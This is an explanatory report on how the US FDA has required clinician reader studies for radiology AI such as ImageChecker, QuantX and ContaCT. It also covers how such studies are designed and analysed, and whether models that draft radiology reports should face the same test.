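# Clinician reader studies for radiology AI, and what they imply for general-purpose models that draft radiology reports

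## Background: radiology reports, device review and the question at issue

A reader study is an experiment in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of medical images under two or more conditions, usually with and without a particular software tool. Investigators compare the readings with a reference standard, which is the best available determination of what each patient had, such as a biopsy result or an expert panel's judgment. The difference in accuracy between the conditions shows the software's effect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may be sold in the country, has required reader studies for some kinds of radiology software but not others.

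Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI devices that FDA authorised from 1995 to the end of 2025. Radiology accounted for 614 of the 792 authorised in the last three of those years. Makers of radiology AI have mostly had to show that a product detects or diagnoses one specific finding. A newer kind of model analyses the whole image and writes much of the report, and it is not obvious that the same test is suitable for it.

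### From X-ray to signed report

When a 60-year-old man has a cough and a fever, his physician might order a chest X-ray. Ideally, the order includes his symptoms and a question to answer, such as whether he has pneumonia. A technologist takes the image, which goes into the hospital's archive and onto the worklist, the queue of examinations waiting for a radiologist. The radiologist compares the image with any earlier ones, dictates a report (usually into speech-recognition software), corrects it and signs it. If a report is needed sooner in the emergency department, the radiologist may issue a preliminary one first.

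The *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, from the American College of Radiology, the US professional society, describes the usual layout of a report, which includes findings and an impression. The findings describe what is on the image in anatomical and radiological terms, such as an opacity in the lower right lung, no fluid around the lungs, and a heart of normal size. The impression interprets them, for example as probable pneumonia, with a repeat X-ray in six weeks to check that it has cleared. The College asks for a specific diagnosis in the impression where possible, a differential diagnosis (a short list of candidate explanations) where appropriate, and any follow-up tests that would settle the diagnosis.

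The impression depends on the clinical context as well as the image. The same opacity in a heavy smoker who has lost weight and has no fever raises the possibility of a tumour. According to the Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025), this context lets the radiologist offer a few likely diagnoses instead of a textbook list. A report can therefore go wrong if the radiologist misses the opacity, or describes it correctly but misjudges what it means.

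The College also has a view on drafts. Its guidance bars non-physician staff from interpreting images, and it counts a text as an interpretation because of its content, even when the text is a draft that only the radiologist will ever read. The rule covers people, not software. The reasoning carries over fairly well, though: the words "no pneumothorax" express a judgement about the image, whoever or whatever put them on the page. (A pneumothorax is air around the lung, which can make it collapse.)

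### Where software comes in

Triage software (CADt, for computer-aided triage) analyses each new examination before the radiologist opens the image, and moves suspected emergencies up the worklist. The radiologist then reads those images as usual, but sooner.

Detection software (CADe) marks suspicious places on an image. Qure.ai's qXR-Detect, for example, draws boxes around possible lung nodules and other abnormalities on a chest X-ray (Imaging Technology News, 2026). Diagnosis software (CADx) characterises a finding, for instance by estimating how likely a nodule is to be malignant. With both types, the radiologist still decides how to interpret the output and writes the entire report.

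Detection and triage tools add work that their accuracy figures tend not to show, because somebody has to check every mark to find the false ones. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), "In some ways, detection and triage algorithms can slow radiology down".

Report-drafting products all work at the writing stage, but they do different things. HOPPR's Presto, on sale since June 2026, collects findings from the AI models a practice has chosen and puts them into the radiologist's own template (Imaging Technology News, *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows*, 2026). DeepHealth's Reporting Pro combines speech recognition with AI findings and AI-written impressions (Imaging Technology News, *DeepHealth Launches Reporting Pro to Automate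 Radiology Report Writing*, 2026). The most ambitious products generate text directly from the image. Aidoc's First Read would analyse a chest X-ray and produce a preliminary report covering more than 100 findings, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026).

Louis Blankemeier, who runs Cognita, another company with a drafting model, told Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, that going straight from image to text shifts the radiologist's job from dictating a report to checking and editing one. People who check a machine's work are prone to automation bias, which means they tend to accept its suggestion even when their own judgement or the evidence points the other way. Radiologists may look less closely at an image when they are given a fluent paragraph that already contains the conclusion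 than when they are given a box marking one spot to check again. If the paragraph omits a finding, nothing on the page prompts them to query it. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, asked Palmer whether radiologists might dilute their expertise by accepting mediocre reports.

### How FDA sorts devices

FDA puts every medical device into one of three classes according to the risk it poses in its intended use. The intended use is the maker's claim about what the device is for, who will use it and on which patients. FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, whose intended use is to cut tissue. Adding "for making incisions in the cornea" to the label makes the claim more specialised.

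Class I devices have the lowest risk and need only general controls, the baseline duties that apply to every device, such as registration and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices need more than general controls, and FDA knows enough about each device type to write special controls for it, which can include performance standards, specific tests or surveillance after sale. Class III devices have the highest risk, and general and special controls cannot give FDA sufficient assurance about them.

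Most AI devices reach the market by 510(k) clearance. Lee and Youn put the share at 96.2%. The maker must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. According to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the two devices must have the same intended use. They must also either share the same technological characteristics or differ in ways that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If they differ, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as a marketed one. Because the standard is comparative, FDA relies partly on its earlier judgement of the predicate. The further the new device departs from the predicate in ways that could affect safety or effectiveness, the more evidence the maker must provide.

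FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification* explains that a new type of device, with no predicate, automatically falls into Class III whatever its risk. If the risk is low or moderate, the maker can request a lower class through De Novo classification. The maker argues, on the device's own merits, that general controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* explains that if FDA agrees, it writes a regulation for the new type, with special controls if the type belongs in Class II, and later makers can use the device as their predicate. The first successful application therefore strongly influences what later makers must prove.

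Premarket approval (PMA) is the route for Class III devices, and FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* calls it the agency's most stringent application. The maker cannot rely on a predicate device and must supply enough valid scientific evidence, from laboratory work and clinical investigations, to show that the device itself is safe and effective for its intended use.

Because every step of device review starts from the intended use, the type of model inside a product has very little bearing on what the product is authorised to do. In September 2026 DeepHealth obtained 510(k) clearance for a chest X-ray product that runs on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that the clearance is for detection software covering four categories of chest finding. The clearance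 does not cover writing reports, whatever else the underlying model could do. Similarly, Aidoc's First Read shares an architecture with the company's cleared triage software for abdominal CT scans, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*, but Aidoc still needs separate authorisation for drafting reports.

The "breakthrough" status in these headlines gives a company more frequent contact with FDA, some flexibility in trial design and a prioritised review, but does not permit it to sell the device. Palmer reported that Aidoc's designation applies to First Read's detection and description of four life-threatening findings, far fewer than the 100 or more that the tool would cover. As of June 2026, FDA had authorised none of the image-to-text drafting tools that Palmer described. Harrison.ai announced a designation for its own drafting software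 in late November, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), and described the product as investigational and not cleared.

### Measuring accuracy: 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital runs detection software for pneumothorax on 1,000 chest X-rays, and 50 of the patients have the condition. The numbers are invented.

| | Pneumothorax present | Pneumothorax absent | Total |
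|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the image | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Software does not flag it | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of those patients whom the software flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%.

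With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, only 45 of the 140 flags are right, about one in three. If the prevalence falls to 1% and the software doesn't change, it will flag 9 of the 10 patients with a pneumothorax and 99 of the 990 without, so about one flag in twelve will be right. Sensitivity and specificity are still 90%, but the radiologist's experience of the software is much worse, which is Langlotz's complaint.

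Sensitivity and specificity also trade off against each other. Software of this kind usually computes a score for each image and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. The 90/90 result comes from one threshold. A stricter threshold might give a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%, and a looser one 96% and 80%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the pair for every threshold, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) on the horizontal.

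The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the plot in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Joining the three points above to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area of about 0.95. If radiologists rate their suspicion of each image on a scale, investigators can also draw one ROC curve for their unaided readings and another for their readings with the software. Reader studies often report the difference between the two areas as a main result.

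AUC averages performance over all thresholds, including ones no hospital would choose, and does not account for the difference in harm between a missed pneumothorax and a false alarm. It also requires a single yes-or-no question and a score for each case, neither of which a paragraph of prose provides.

### One finding, or anything at all

A general-purpose multimodal model accepts both images and text, answers open-ended requests, and was not built for any one clinical task. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A user can ask such a model to write a report on a chest X-ray and then to summarise a contract. "Foundation model" is a wider term that also covers models confined to medical images, such as DeepHealth's. The drafting products from Aidoc, Cognita and Harrison.ai are made for radiology, so their makers can specify which examinations they are for. Like general-purpose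 models, they produce open-ended output, which is the source of most of the difficulty in testing both.

The pneumothorax detector can give only two answers, so one small table can record all its correct and incorrect results. A drafted report may contain a dozen statements, which can be wrong in different ways. It may place the right abnormality on the wrong side, get the size wrong, or call a nodule new when it was there last year. Hong has found drafting models generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely, with large differences between models, and some still describe things that are not on the image. Blankemeier told Palmer that testing every possible finding separately would be "infeasible".

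False positives are also a bigger problem for a model that checks for many findings. Sham Sokka of DeepHealth told Palmer that developers of single-finding tools have concentrated on high sensitivity, while a report generator has to be highly specific as well. A model that checked for 100 findings with 99% specificity on each, far better than the detector in the table, would put an average of one false finding in a healthy patient's draft. If the errors were independent, which is unlikely in practice, only about 37% of healthy patients would get a draft with no false findings.

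### The question

Should a general-purpose multimodal model have to pass a clinician reader study before any use in report drafting?

The argument for requiring a reader study starts from the fact that patients get the report the radiologist signs, so what matters is how accurate the radiologist and the draft are together. Testing the drafts alone cannot establish this. If radiologists catch nearly every error, a mediocre draft takes up their time but does little other harm. If they tend to approve drafts without checking them carefully, even a model that scores well on its own could make reports worse in the cases where it is wrong. To find out which happens, a study has to give radiologists the drafts.

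The arguments on the other side are the infeasibility that Blankemeier describes and the harm of delay. Imaging volumes are growing faster than the supply of radiologists, and some patients already wait a long time for a result. A study of only a few findings might also create false confidence about all the others.

The breadth of "any use" matters because it covers both a model that writes a whole report from the image and one that proposes an impression from findings a radiologist has just dictated. The second model never receives the image. It can still get the meaning of the findings wrong, and a tired radiologist can still sign what it wrote, but it is less clear what an experiment designed around image interpretation would measure in that case.

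## Which radiology software had to show a reader study

FDA writes separate special controls for each type of radiology software, so makers have had to run reader studies for some types and not for others. Five types are relevant here, each with its own section in the federal regulations on radiology devices.

### What the regulations require

Diagnosis software comes under section 892.2060 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*. The maker must supply test results showing that the device "improves reader performance in the intended use population". The maker has to measure the improvement with accuracy statistics such as sensitivity, specificity or an ROC curve, and include enough cases from important subgroups (patients with other diseases, say, or images from different scanners) to estimate performance in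 each. The maker must also run a standalone test, which measures the software's output with no clinician involved, but can't submit it in place of the reader result.

The regulation for detection software, 892.2070, dates from FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020). It too requires the maker to show that the device "improves reader performance", but a reader study is only one of the methods it lists. Depending on the device, the maker may instead use standalone tests or a side-by-side comparison. FDA can therefore accept indirect evidence that readers benefit. If an older device is known to help radiologists, and a new one marks the same things at least as well, the new one ought to help them too.

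For triage software (section 892.2080), FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) requires the maker to run a standalone test and show that the device "will provide effective triage", for example through "improved time to review of prioritized images". The maker does not have to show that clinicians read images more accurately with the software. The definition is correspondingly narrow. Triage software may tell clinicians that an image needs attention, but it may not mark a place on the image or take a case out of the reading queue, and ordinary care "remains the default option for all cases".

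FDA classifies software that both marks and characterises findings under section 892.2090. One example is MammoScreen 4, which analyses mammograms. Its maker ran three multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) studies, in which several clinicians interpret many cases, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes and summarises FDA device files. One study covered conventional 2D mammograms, another covered 3D mammograms, and the third covered both together with the patient's earlier examinations.

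Section 892.2050, as reprinted in FDA's 2022 guidance on detection devices, covers software for image "manipulation, enhancement, or quantification", including semi-automated measurements. Its special controls are voluntary technical standards for image formats, communication and display, with nothing about readers. FDA also regulates a few detection devices under this section, and for those the guidance recommends much more than the regulation does.

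| Device type | Maker's claim | Evidence required | Did clinicians have to be tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (892.2060) | Helps characterise a lesion as suspicious for cancer | Improved reader performance, plus a standalone test | Yes |
| Detection (892.2070) | Directs attention to parts of an image | Improved reader performance, by a method that suits the device | Usually, unless a comparison with an older device is enough |
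| Detection and diagnosis (892.2090) | Marks a finding and characterises it | Three reader studies in the case of MammoScreen 4 | Yes in that case |
| Triage (892.2080) | Brings urgent cases forward | Effective triage, plus a standalone test | No |
| Image processing (892.2050) | Displays, processes or measures | Technical standards | No, apart from some detection devices |

### ImageChecker

R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000 marked suspicious places on mammograms. FDA approved it in June 1998, and the Federal Register (2018) lists it as the first detection device of its kind. R2 had no predicate device to compare it to, so the company had to go through premarket approval. The system worked on digitised films, as Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998) reported. Radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram themselves before looking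 at the marks.

Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported that radiologists using ImageChecker detected almost 88 of every 100 cancers, up from about 80. Before the approval, FDA medical officer William Sacks told an advisory panel that the system could mark 31–44% more potentially positive mammograms than radiologists would otherwise identify, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*.

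Sacks's estimate concerns marks, and a mark on a missed cancer helps the patient only if the radiologist looks again and agrees with it. False marks can also lead radiologists to call back healthy women for more tests. Burhenne (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, examined whether a detection system could identify lesions that screening had missed and whether it raised radiologists' recall rate. The word "potential" in the title is accurate, because radiologists must still act on the marks for the software to improve detection.

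The makers' later claims were also conditional. Diagnostic Imaging's *New version R2 Technology's CAD system clears FDA* reported that R2 tested a newer version of ImageChecker against data from the trials behind the 1998 approval, and that its executives believed the new version could lead to early detection of 14,200 more cancers for every 100,000 that mammography found. In effect, the first approval had settled that radiologists would respond to marks, so R2 could argue that better marks would lead them to find more cancers.

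A later mammography detector, Parascript's AccuDetect, had more direct evidence. Twelve radiologists read 240 cases with and without the software, and Innolitics' *PARASCRIPT ACCUDETECT 6.1.0* gives their average AUC as 0.914 without it and 0.930 with it. Their sensitivity for recalling patients rose from 91.9% to 93.4% and their specificity from 65.5% to 70.3%. The gain in AUC is small, but the study measured radiologists' decisions, and in this test they caught slightly more cancers and recalled fewer healthy women when they used the software.

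### QuantX: one product, two claims

QuantX, made by Quantitative Insights, analyses MRI scans of the breast. FDA authorised it twice in 2017, two months apart, for different things.

The first authorisation, in May, was a 510(k) clearance as image-processing software. The radiologist selected a region, and the software outlined it and calculated its volume and surface area, according to Innolitics' *QuantX*. The clearance's public file contains no comparison of readers with and without the software, though Innolitics notes that such details are often in the unpublished part of a submission.

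In July FDA granted De Novo classification to QuantX as diagnosis software, which created the device type in section 892.2060. QuantX now combined lesion features into a single number, the QI score, and showed the radiologist similar lesions from a database, each labelled benign or malignant. Both authorisations described the product as helping radiologists with the "assessment and characterization of breast abnormalities", but the new output went beyond describing a lesion by measurements such as volume and surface area. Showing a radiologist similar lesions that mostly turned out to be cancer is close to giving an opinion about the lesion.

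FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *QuantX*, describes the reader study the company ran for this second claim. Nineteen radiologists read 111 cases, 54 with cancer and 57 without. For each case, they first used conventional tools and recorded how likely the lesion was to be malignant. After that answer was locked, they saw the QuantX output and answered again. Their average AUC rose from 0.7055 to 0.7575, a gain of 0.052 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.102).

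The confidence interval for that result only just excludes zero. A second method of calculating AUC, also in the study plan, gave a gain of 0.049 with an interval from −0.001 to 0.099, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The plan did not specify which method would take precedence if they disagreed. FDA concluded that the study had "marginally met" its main goal.

FDA listed other weaknesses. The training materials gave readers an optimistic account of the software's accuracy, which may have inclined them to trust it. Thirteen cases came from an earlier reader study of a similar device. Readers also had no earlier scans or patient history, which they might have in practice. FDA still judged that the software was unlikely to make radiologists worse and would help some of them, and that its probable benefits outweighed its risks.

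The standalone results help explain why FDA wanted readers involved. The QI score had an AUC of 0.86 on the database the company used to build the software, and 0.75 on the reader-study cases, which included some chosen for their difficulty. The AUC on those cases fell to 0.71 when it was calculated from the points where the study's radiologists clicked to select the lesion. The software's accuracy therefore depended partly on the person using it, which a test without users would not have shown.

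### ContaCT and the triage route

ContaCT, made by Viz.ai, checks for large vessel occlusion, a blockage of a major artery in the brain that causes severe strokes. It analyses a CT angiogram, a scan that shows the blood vessels. If it finds a suspected blockage, it sends an alert to a specialist's phone while a radiologist reads the scan as usual. FDA granted it De Novo classification in February 2018, and that decision created the triage device type.

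Viz.ai tested the software alone, without a reader study, on 300 scans from two US sites. About half of the scans showed a blockage, and neuroradiologists' judgement was the reference standard. According to the decision summary in Innolitics' *ContaCT*, sensitivity was 87.8% and specificity 89.6%.

The company also compared notification times. Only 85 of the 300 patients' reports included the time when the radiologist alerted a specialist, and 44 of those 85 patients had a blockage that ContaCT had also found. For these 44, the radiologist alerted a specialist an average of 58.7 minutes after the scan, while ContaCT sent its notification after an average of 7.3 minutes. ContaCT was faster in 42 of the 44 cases.

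This comparison somewhat favors the software because it leaves out every blockage that ContaCT missed. FDA acknowledged the possible bias but reasoned that a 51-minute difference was large enough to outweigh it, which seems fair. A bigger limitation is that the study timed ContaCT only until it sent the notification. It did not measure how soon a specialist looked at the phone or whether any patient got treatment earlier.

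FDA accepted the absence of a reader study because "the device doesn't have diagnostic outputs other than the notification". It went through what would happen to the patient in each possible case:

- If ContaCT correctly finds a blockage, the specialist gets involved sooner.
- If it misses one, it sends no notification, and the radiologist reads the scan just as if the software did not exist.
- If it raises a false alarm, the specialist looks at the images, dismisses them and loses a little time.
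- If it correctly stays silent, nothing changes.

At worst, therefore, a patient receives the care they would have had anyway. This is a good argument as long as the software does not affect the radiologist's own reading. ContaCT keeps its notification well separated from that reading by sending it to a different doctor.

In March 2019 FDA cleared a later triage product, CureMetrix's cmTriage, with ContaCT as its predicate. The software puts the word "Suspicious" next to some screening mammograms in the radiologist's worklist and leaves the others blank. CureMetrix tested it without clinicians on 1,255 sets of mammograms, and it reached an AUC of 0.951 (FDA, 2019). The company timed only how long the software took to return a result, which averaged 3.35 minutes. There was no comparison with ordinary care like the one for ContaCT.

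With cmTriage, the same radiologist sees the flag and reads the mammogram. At the default setting, if 0.5% of screened women had cancer, the software would flag 24% of examinations, and about one flagged woman in 50 would have cancer. The absence of a flag may matter more, because a radiologist who learns that cancers are rare among unflagged examinations could start reading those less carefully. FDA recognised a related risk, that clinicians might use triage output to help with diagnosis, and relied on performance testing and labelling to control it. CureMetrix's tests did not show whether the flags changed how radiologists read.

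### The 2020 reclassification

For two decades after ImageChecker, similar detection software also needed premarket approval. The FDA approved 11 such devices between 1998 and 2018, for mammograms, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and dental X-rays. In June 2018 it proposed moving them to Class II, where makers could use the 510(k) route, and it issued the final order in January 2020.

The main reason was FDA's experience with detection software. Its radiology advisers had discussed how to evaluate such software in 2008 and 2009, and the agency had published guidance on it in 2012. By 2018 FDA believed it understood the risks well enough to write special controls for them. The most important risks were false marks, which could lead to unnecessary biopsies, and missed abnormalities, which could delay a diagnosis. According to the Federal Register notice, FDA addressed both by requiring evidence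 that readers performed better with the device, for instance from a reader study. If a new device had the same intended use as an older one but different technology, testing both on the same images might be enough.

FDA also cited these devices' safety record. In the previous ten years it had received no reports of harm or malfunction, and the only recall was of a device that a company had distributed without approval. Software for finding colon polyps and lung nodules on CT scans was already in Class II and had a similar record.

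The lack of reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because a detector that did no good could also have none. Reporting works well for devices that break. But if a detector fails to mark a cancer and the radiologist also misses it, the patient may not find out for a year or more, and nobody has much reason to blame the software.

One of the two commenters on the proposal asked which products it covered and gave three examples. FDA replied that software that marks regions for the radiologist to look at was probably detection software and within the order. Software that gives a numerical measure of disease risk was probably diagnosis software, and software that suggests which case to read first was probably triage software.

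The other commenter supported the change but wanted more safeguards, and FDA turned down all of them:

- **Data collection after sale, to check that devices performed in practice as they had in testing.** FDA replied that it had not required such studies in nearly 20 years and had seen no signals that they were necessary. It could still order surveillance of a particular device if certain conditions were met.
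- **Periodic retraining of clinicians.** FDA thought that the required labelling, which describes the intended user and the right way to read with the device, dealt with the risk of misuse.
- **A quality-assurance process for each device.** FDA agreed that quality assurance was useful, but said that existing rules on manufacturing and labelling already covered it and that makers should decide how to check for changes in performance.

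The first of these answers is partly circular, because FDA was unlikely to see many signals from studies it had not required. Researchers outside the agency had studied mammography detectors in ordinary use, and FDA's proposal cited some of their work. But the final order still relied almost entirely on testing before sale for proof.

Reader studies continued after the move to the easier route. According to Innolitics, Overjet compared clinicians' readings with and without its dental software PARL Assist, which went through 510(k), and found that AUC was 0.048 higher with the software.

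### When a detection device can skip the reader study

The 2022 guidance sets out when standalone testing is enough. It is not binding, and it applies only to the detection devices that FDA keeps under section 892.2050, which look for abnormalities on colon CT, lung CT and chest X-rays. Its starting point is that a standalone test may not be adequate, because "the reader is an integral part of the diagnostic process".

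The main exception is for a maker that can run the new device and its predicate on the same images and score them in the same way. The new device must then find more abnormalities without making more false marks, or make fewer false marks without finding fewer abnormalities. An improvement in the curve that plots abnormalities found against false marks also counts. In every case, the new device's correct and false marks must be in reasonably similar places to the predicate's.

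An invented example shows why FDA includes the condition about similar places. Suppose the old version of a program finds 80 of 100 lung nodules and the new version finds 85, with the same number of false marks. The new version could have found 18 nodules that the old one missed and lost 13 that it used to find. If the 13 are faint nodules that radiologists also tend to overlook, and the 18 are obvious ones that they would have seen anyway, radiologists could do worse with the new version than with the old one.

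FDA expects this exception to apply mostly when a maker updates its own product, since companies rarely have access to a competitor's software. Otherwise, makers should generally expect to need a reader study, for example when a device on its own performs worse than the predicate, marks substantially different things, has new indications for use, or takes a new kind of image as input. These studies usually compare how radiologists read with the device and without it.

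### Does a drafted report resemble triage or detection?

In all these cases, the evidence FDA wanted depended much more on what the maker claimed and how much the clinician would rely on the output when interpreting the image than on the underlying technology. Quantitative Insights ran its reader study for the version of QuantX that compared a lesion with known cancers, while CureMetrix could sell mammography software without a reader study because it claimed only that the software sorted the worklist.

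Whether software has to improve reader performance depends on whether clinicians use its output while making the diagnosis, not on how serious the disease is. Software that looks for tooth decay has to, because the dentist looks at its marks while deciding whether there is a cavity. Stroke software such as ContaCT does not, because the radiologist reading the scan may never see its notification.

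The pattern has exceptions. Before 2020, software that found lung nodules on X-rays needed premarket approval and software that found them on CT scans did not, although the claim was much the same. When a maker wants to rely on a predicate, large technical differences can also make a new reader study necessary. Triage software can do without a reader study because somebody still reads every scan in full, and FDA has been consistent about that limit. In its 2022 guidance, FDA left out software that would declare some scans normal so that no clinician has to read them, and advised makers of such software to consult the agency. When FDA cleared a Harrison.ai triage product for brain CT in March 2026, the indications excluded using it to rule out disease, according to Innolitics.

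FDA's reasoning about ContaCT does not carry over to models that draft reports, although their makers could also point out that a radiologist checks and signs every report. When ContaCT misses something, the radiologist still reads the scan as usual. But if a drafted chest X-ray report leaves out a small pneumothorax, the radiologist reads the image with the incomplete report already on the screen, and there may be no other reading to catch the mistake. A false finding in a draft is also worse than a false alarm in triage, because it will go into the patient's record unless the radiologist notices and removes it.

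A draft functions much more like detection and diagnosis software. The words "opacity in the lower right lung" direct attention to part of the image, as a box would, and "probable pneumonia" characterises what is there. A draft also normally lists findings that are absent, which detection software usually doesn't do. ImageChecker's output contained no explicit statement about the parts of a mammogram it left unmarked, and the radiologist had already looked at them. A radiologist given a draft that includes "no pleural effusion" reads that conclusion before looking for an effusion.

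A maker could reduce this influence by withholding the draft until the radiologist had recorded some findings, much as ImageChecker withheld its marks. But that would remove most of the time saving, which is a large part of what these products offer. Drafting tools are meant to provide the same kind of benefit as triage software, but they carry the risks of detection software, so a study would have to measure both speed and accuracy to assess them.

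A model that writes only the impression, from findings the radiologist has dictated, is harder to classify. The radiologist read the image without help, so the software did not influence the findings, but it may influence the diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis carries the risk that FDA was concerned about with diagnosis software.

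## How a reader study is designed and analysed

FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is the main source of advice for makers who have to show that their software improves reader performance. It is a non-binding companion to the guidance on when detection software can skip a reader study, and FDA wrote it for detection software, not for diagnosis or triage products. According to Innolitics' *2022 FDA Guidance* (2022), the agency has also cited it for other kinds of device, although in early 2024 FDA's expectations still varied considerably even for detection software.

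The most realistic experiment would be a field test, in which clinicians use the software on current patients, but this requires many patients if the disease is rare. With five cancers per 1,000 women screened, a trial would need about 20,000 women to include 100 cancers. Makers therefore usually run a retrospective study, in which clinicians read old images under controlled conditions. The images come from patients whose diagnosis is now known. FDA accepts this as a possible substitute for a field test.

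It also calls for makers to fix the whole plan in advance, including the hypothesis, the statistical methods, the numbers of readers and cases, and the result that will count as success. The QuantX study had two conflicting AUC calculations, which can happen when the plan isn't fixed in advance.

### Cases and the reference standard

FDA asks for written criteria for selecting cases. One acceptable method is to include every consecutive case at each hospital that meets the criteria. The cases must be independent of those the maker used to develop the software and cover an appropriate range of normal and diseased patients.

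A random sample of patients may include very few with the disease, so makers may add diseased cases, which is called enrichment. They may also do what FDA calls stress testing, which means choosing cases that are harder than usual, such as small polyps in a test of colon software. FDA advises against choosing cases based on how the software performed on them, because a maker could then fill the test with cases the software got right.

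Van Winkel, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues used both methods in *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* (2021), which tested the breast-imaging software Transpara on tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of slices. They selected 240 of 360 examinations from seven US sites, of which 65 (27%) showed cancer, 65 showed benign abnormalities and 110 were normal. Radiologists had graded each cancer as subtle, moderately subtle or obvious, and the researchers planned to include every subtle one, as many moderately subtle ones as were available, and at least five obvious ones. They chose the benign and normal cases at random.

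The reference standard in that study was fairly strong. Biopsy confirmed every cancer, benign findings had either a biopsy or at least six months of follow-up, and normal cases had at least a year of follow-up. Many findings on a chest X-ray are not biopsied, so a panel of experts usually sets the reference standard instead. FDA wants to know how many experts took part, how experienced they were, what patient information they saw and how the maker combined their opinions. Panel members may not also be readers in the study.

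How the panel's opinions are combined can change the test. Suppose two of three panel members think a faint opacity is pneumonia and the third doesn't. Under a majority rule, the case counts as pneumonia. If the maker instead requires unanimity and drops cases on which the panel disagrees, the remaining set will be easier than real practice, because experts tend to disagree about difficult images. FDA recommends that confidence intervals allow for uncertainty in the reference standard when appropriate.

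### Readers and the control arm

The readers should resemble the clinicians who will use the product. FDA warns that a few readers from the same clinic may not represent those users. The 18 radiologists in the Transpara study had been qualified to read mammograms for 2 to 23 years and read 1,000 to 18,000 a year. Half spent less than 75% of their working time on breast imaging.

Readers also need training in the software and the study's rating scale, using cases that are not in the test. Van Winkel and colleagues used 50 practice examinations. The content of the training also matters, which is why FDA counted QuantX's optimistic training materials as a weakness.

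The control arm is the condition that the maker compares the software with, usually the same kind of clinician reading without it. For software meant to act as a second reader, the control could be two clinicians reading each case. A maker can also compare its product directly with the predicate. Where two people already read every examination, as in most European breast screening, a gain over one unaided radiologist would not show that one radiologist with software can replace two.

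The FDA recommends a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, ideally a fully crossed one, in which every reader reads every case under every condition. This design gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases, but it requires many readings. The Transpara study needed 8,640 (18 readers × 240 cases × 2 conditions).

Details of the software's display can also affect the result. FDA mentions the number, size, shape and timing of marks. In the Transpara study, nine radiologists could click on a mark to go straight to the relevant slice, and their average AUC rose by 0.041. The other nine did not have this shortcut, and their average rose by 0.020, with a confidence interval that included zero. The two groups were different people and their intervals overlapped, so the shortcut may not explain the difference. Still, if a maker changes the display after the study, the readers will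 not have tested the version being sold.

### Sequential and crossover reading

The order of the readings depends on how clinicians will use the product. If they are meant to see the software's output only after their own reading, the study can be sequential, as QuantX's was. In this design, the reader assesses a case alone, then immediately sees the output and assesses the case again. Because the two readings are so close together, the reader's mood, fatigue and standards hardly change between them, which removes some random variation.

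A sequential study can exaggerate the software's benefit. Readers spend extra time on each case when they look at it again, and might have found more even without the software. They may also be less thorough at first because they know help is coming. To address this second problem, FDA suggests picking some cases at random for unaided reading only, and telling the reader after the first answer. Readers then have a reason to take every first reading seriously, because they don't know which cases will get a second look.

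When the software's output is available from the start, as a drafted report would normally be, FDA's example is a crossover study. The investigators divide the cases at random into two groups, A and B. In the first session, readers interpret group A without the software and group B with it. In the second, they interpret group A with the software and group B without it. If readers are more tired or more practised in the second session, this affects half of the aided readings and half of the unaided ones, so it cancels out of the comparison. However, using two sessions introduces more random variation than a sequential reading does.

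FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers forget the images. It says a longer gap may be advisable and asks for data to support any other choice. The Transpara study and the study of Overjet's dental software both left at least four weeks between sessions.

### Ratings, scoring and the main result

FDA suggests that readers first make a clinical decision on each case, such as whether to recall the patient, and then rate their suspicion of disease on a finer scale, for instance from 1 to 100. Investigators calculate sensitivity and specificity from the decisions and draw ROC curves from the ratings. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* cites FDA's guidance to support collecting both the decision and the rating.

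Scoring compares each answer with the reference standard. This is simple when the question is whether a patient has cancer, but more complicated when location matters. Suppose a patient has a nodule in the right lung, and the reader marks a harmless spot in the left lung and rates the case 90 out of 100. A patient-level score counts this as a success, while a location-based score counts one missed nodule and one false mark.

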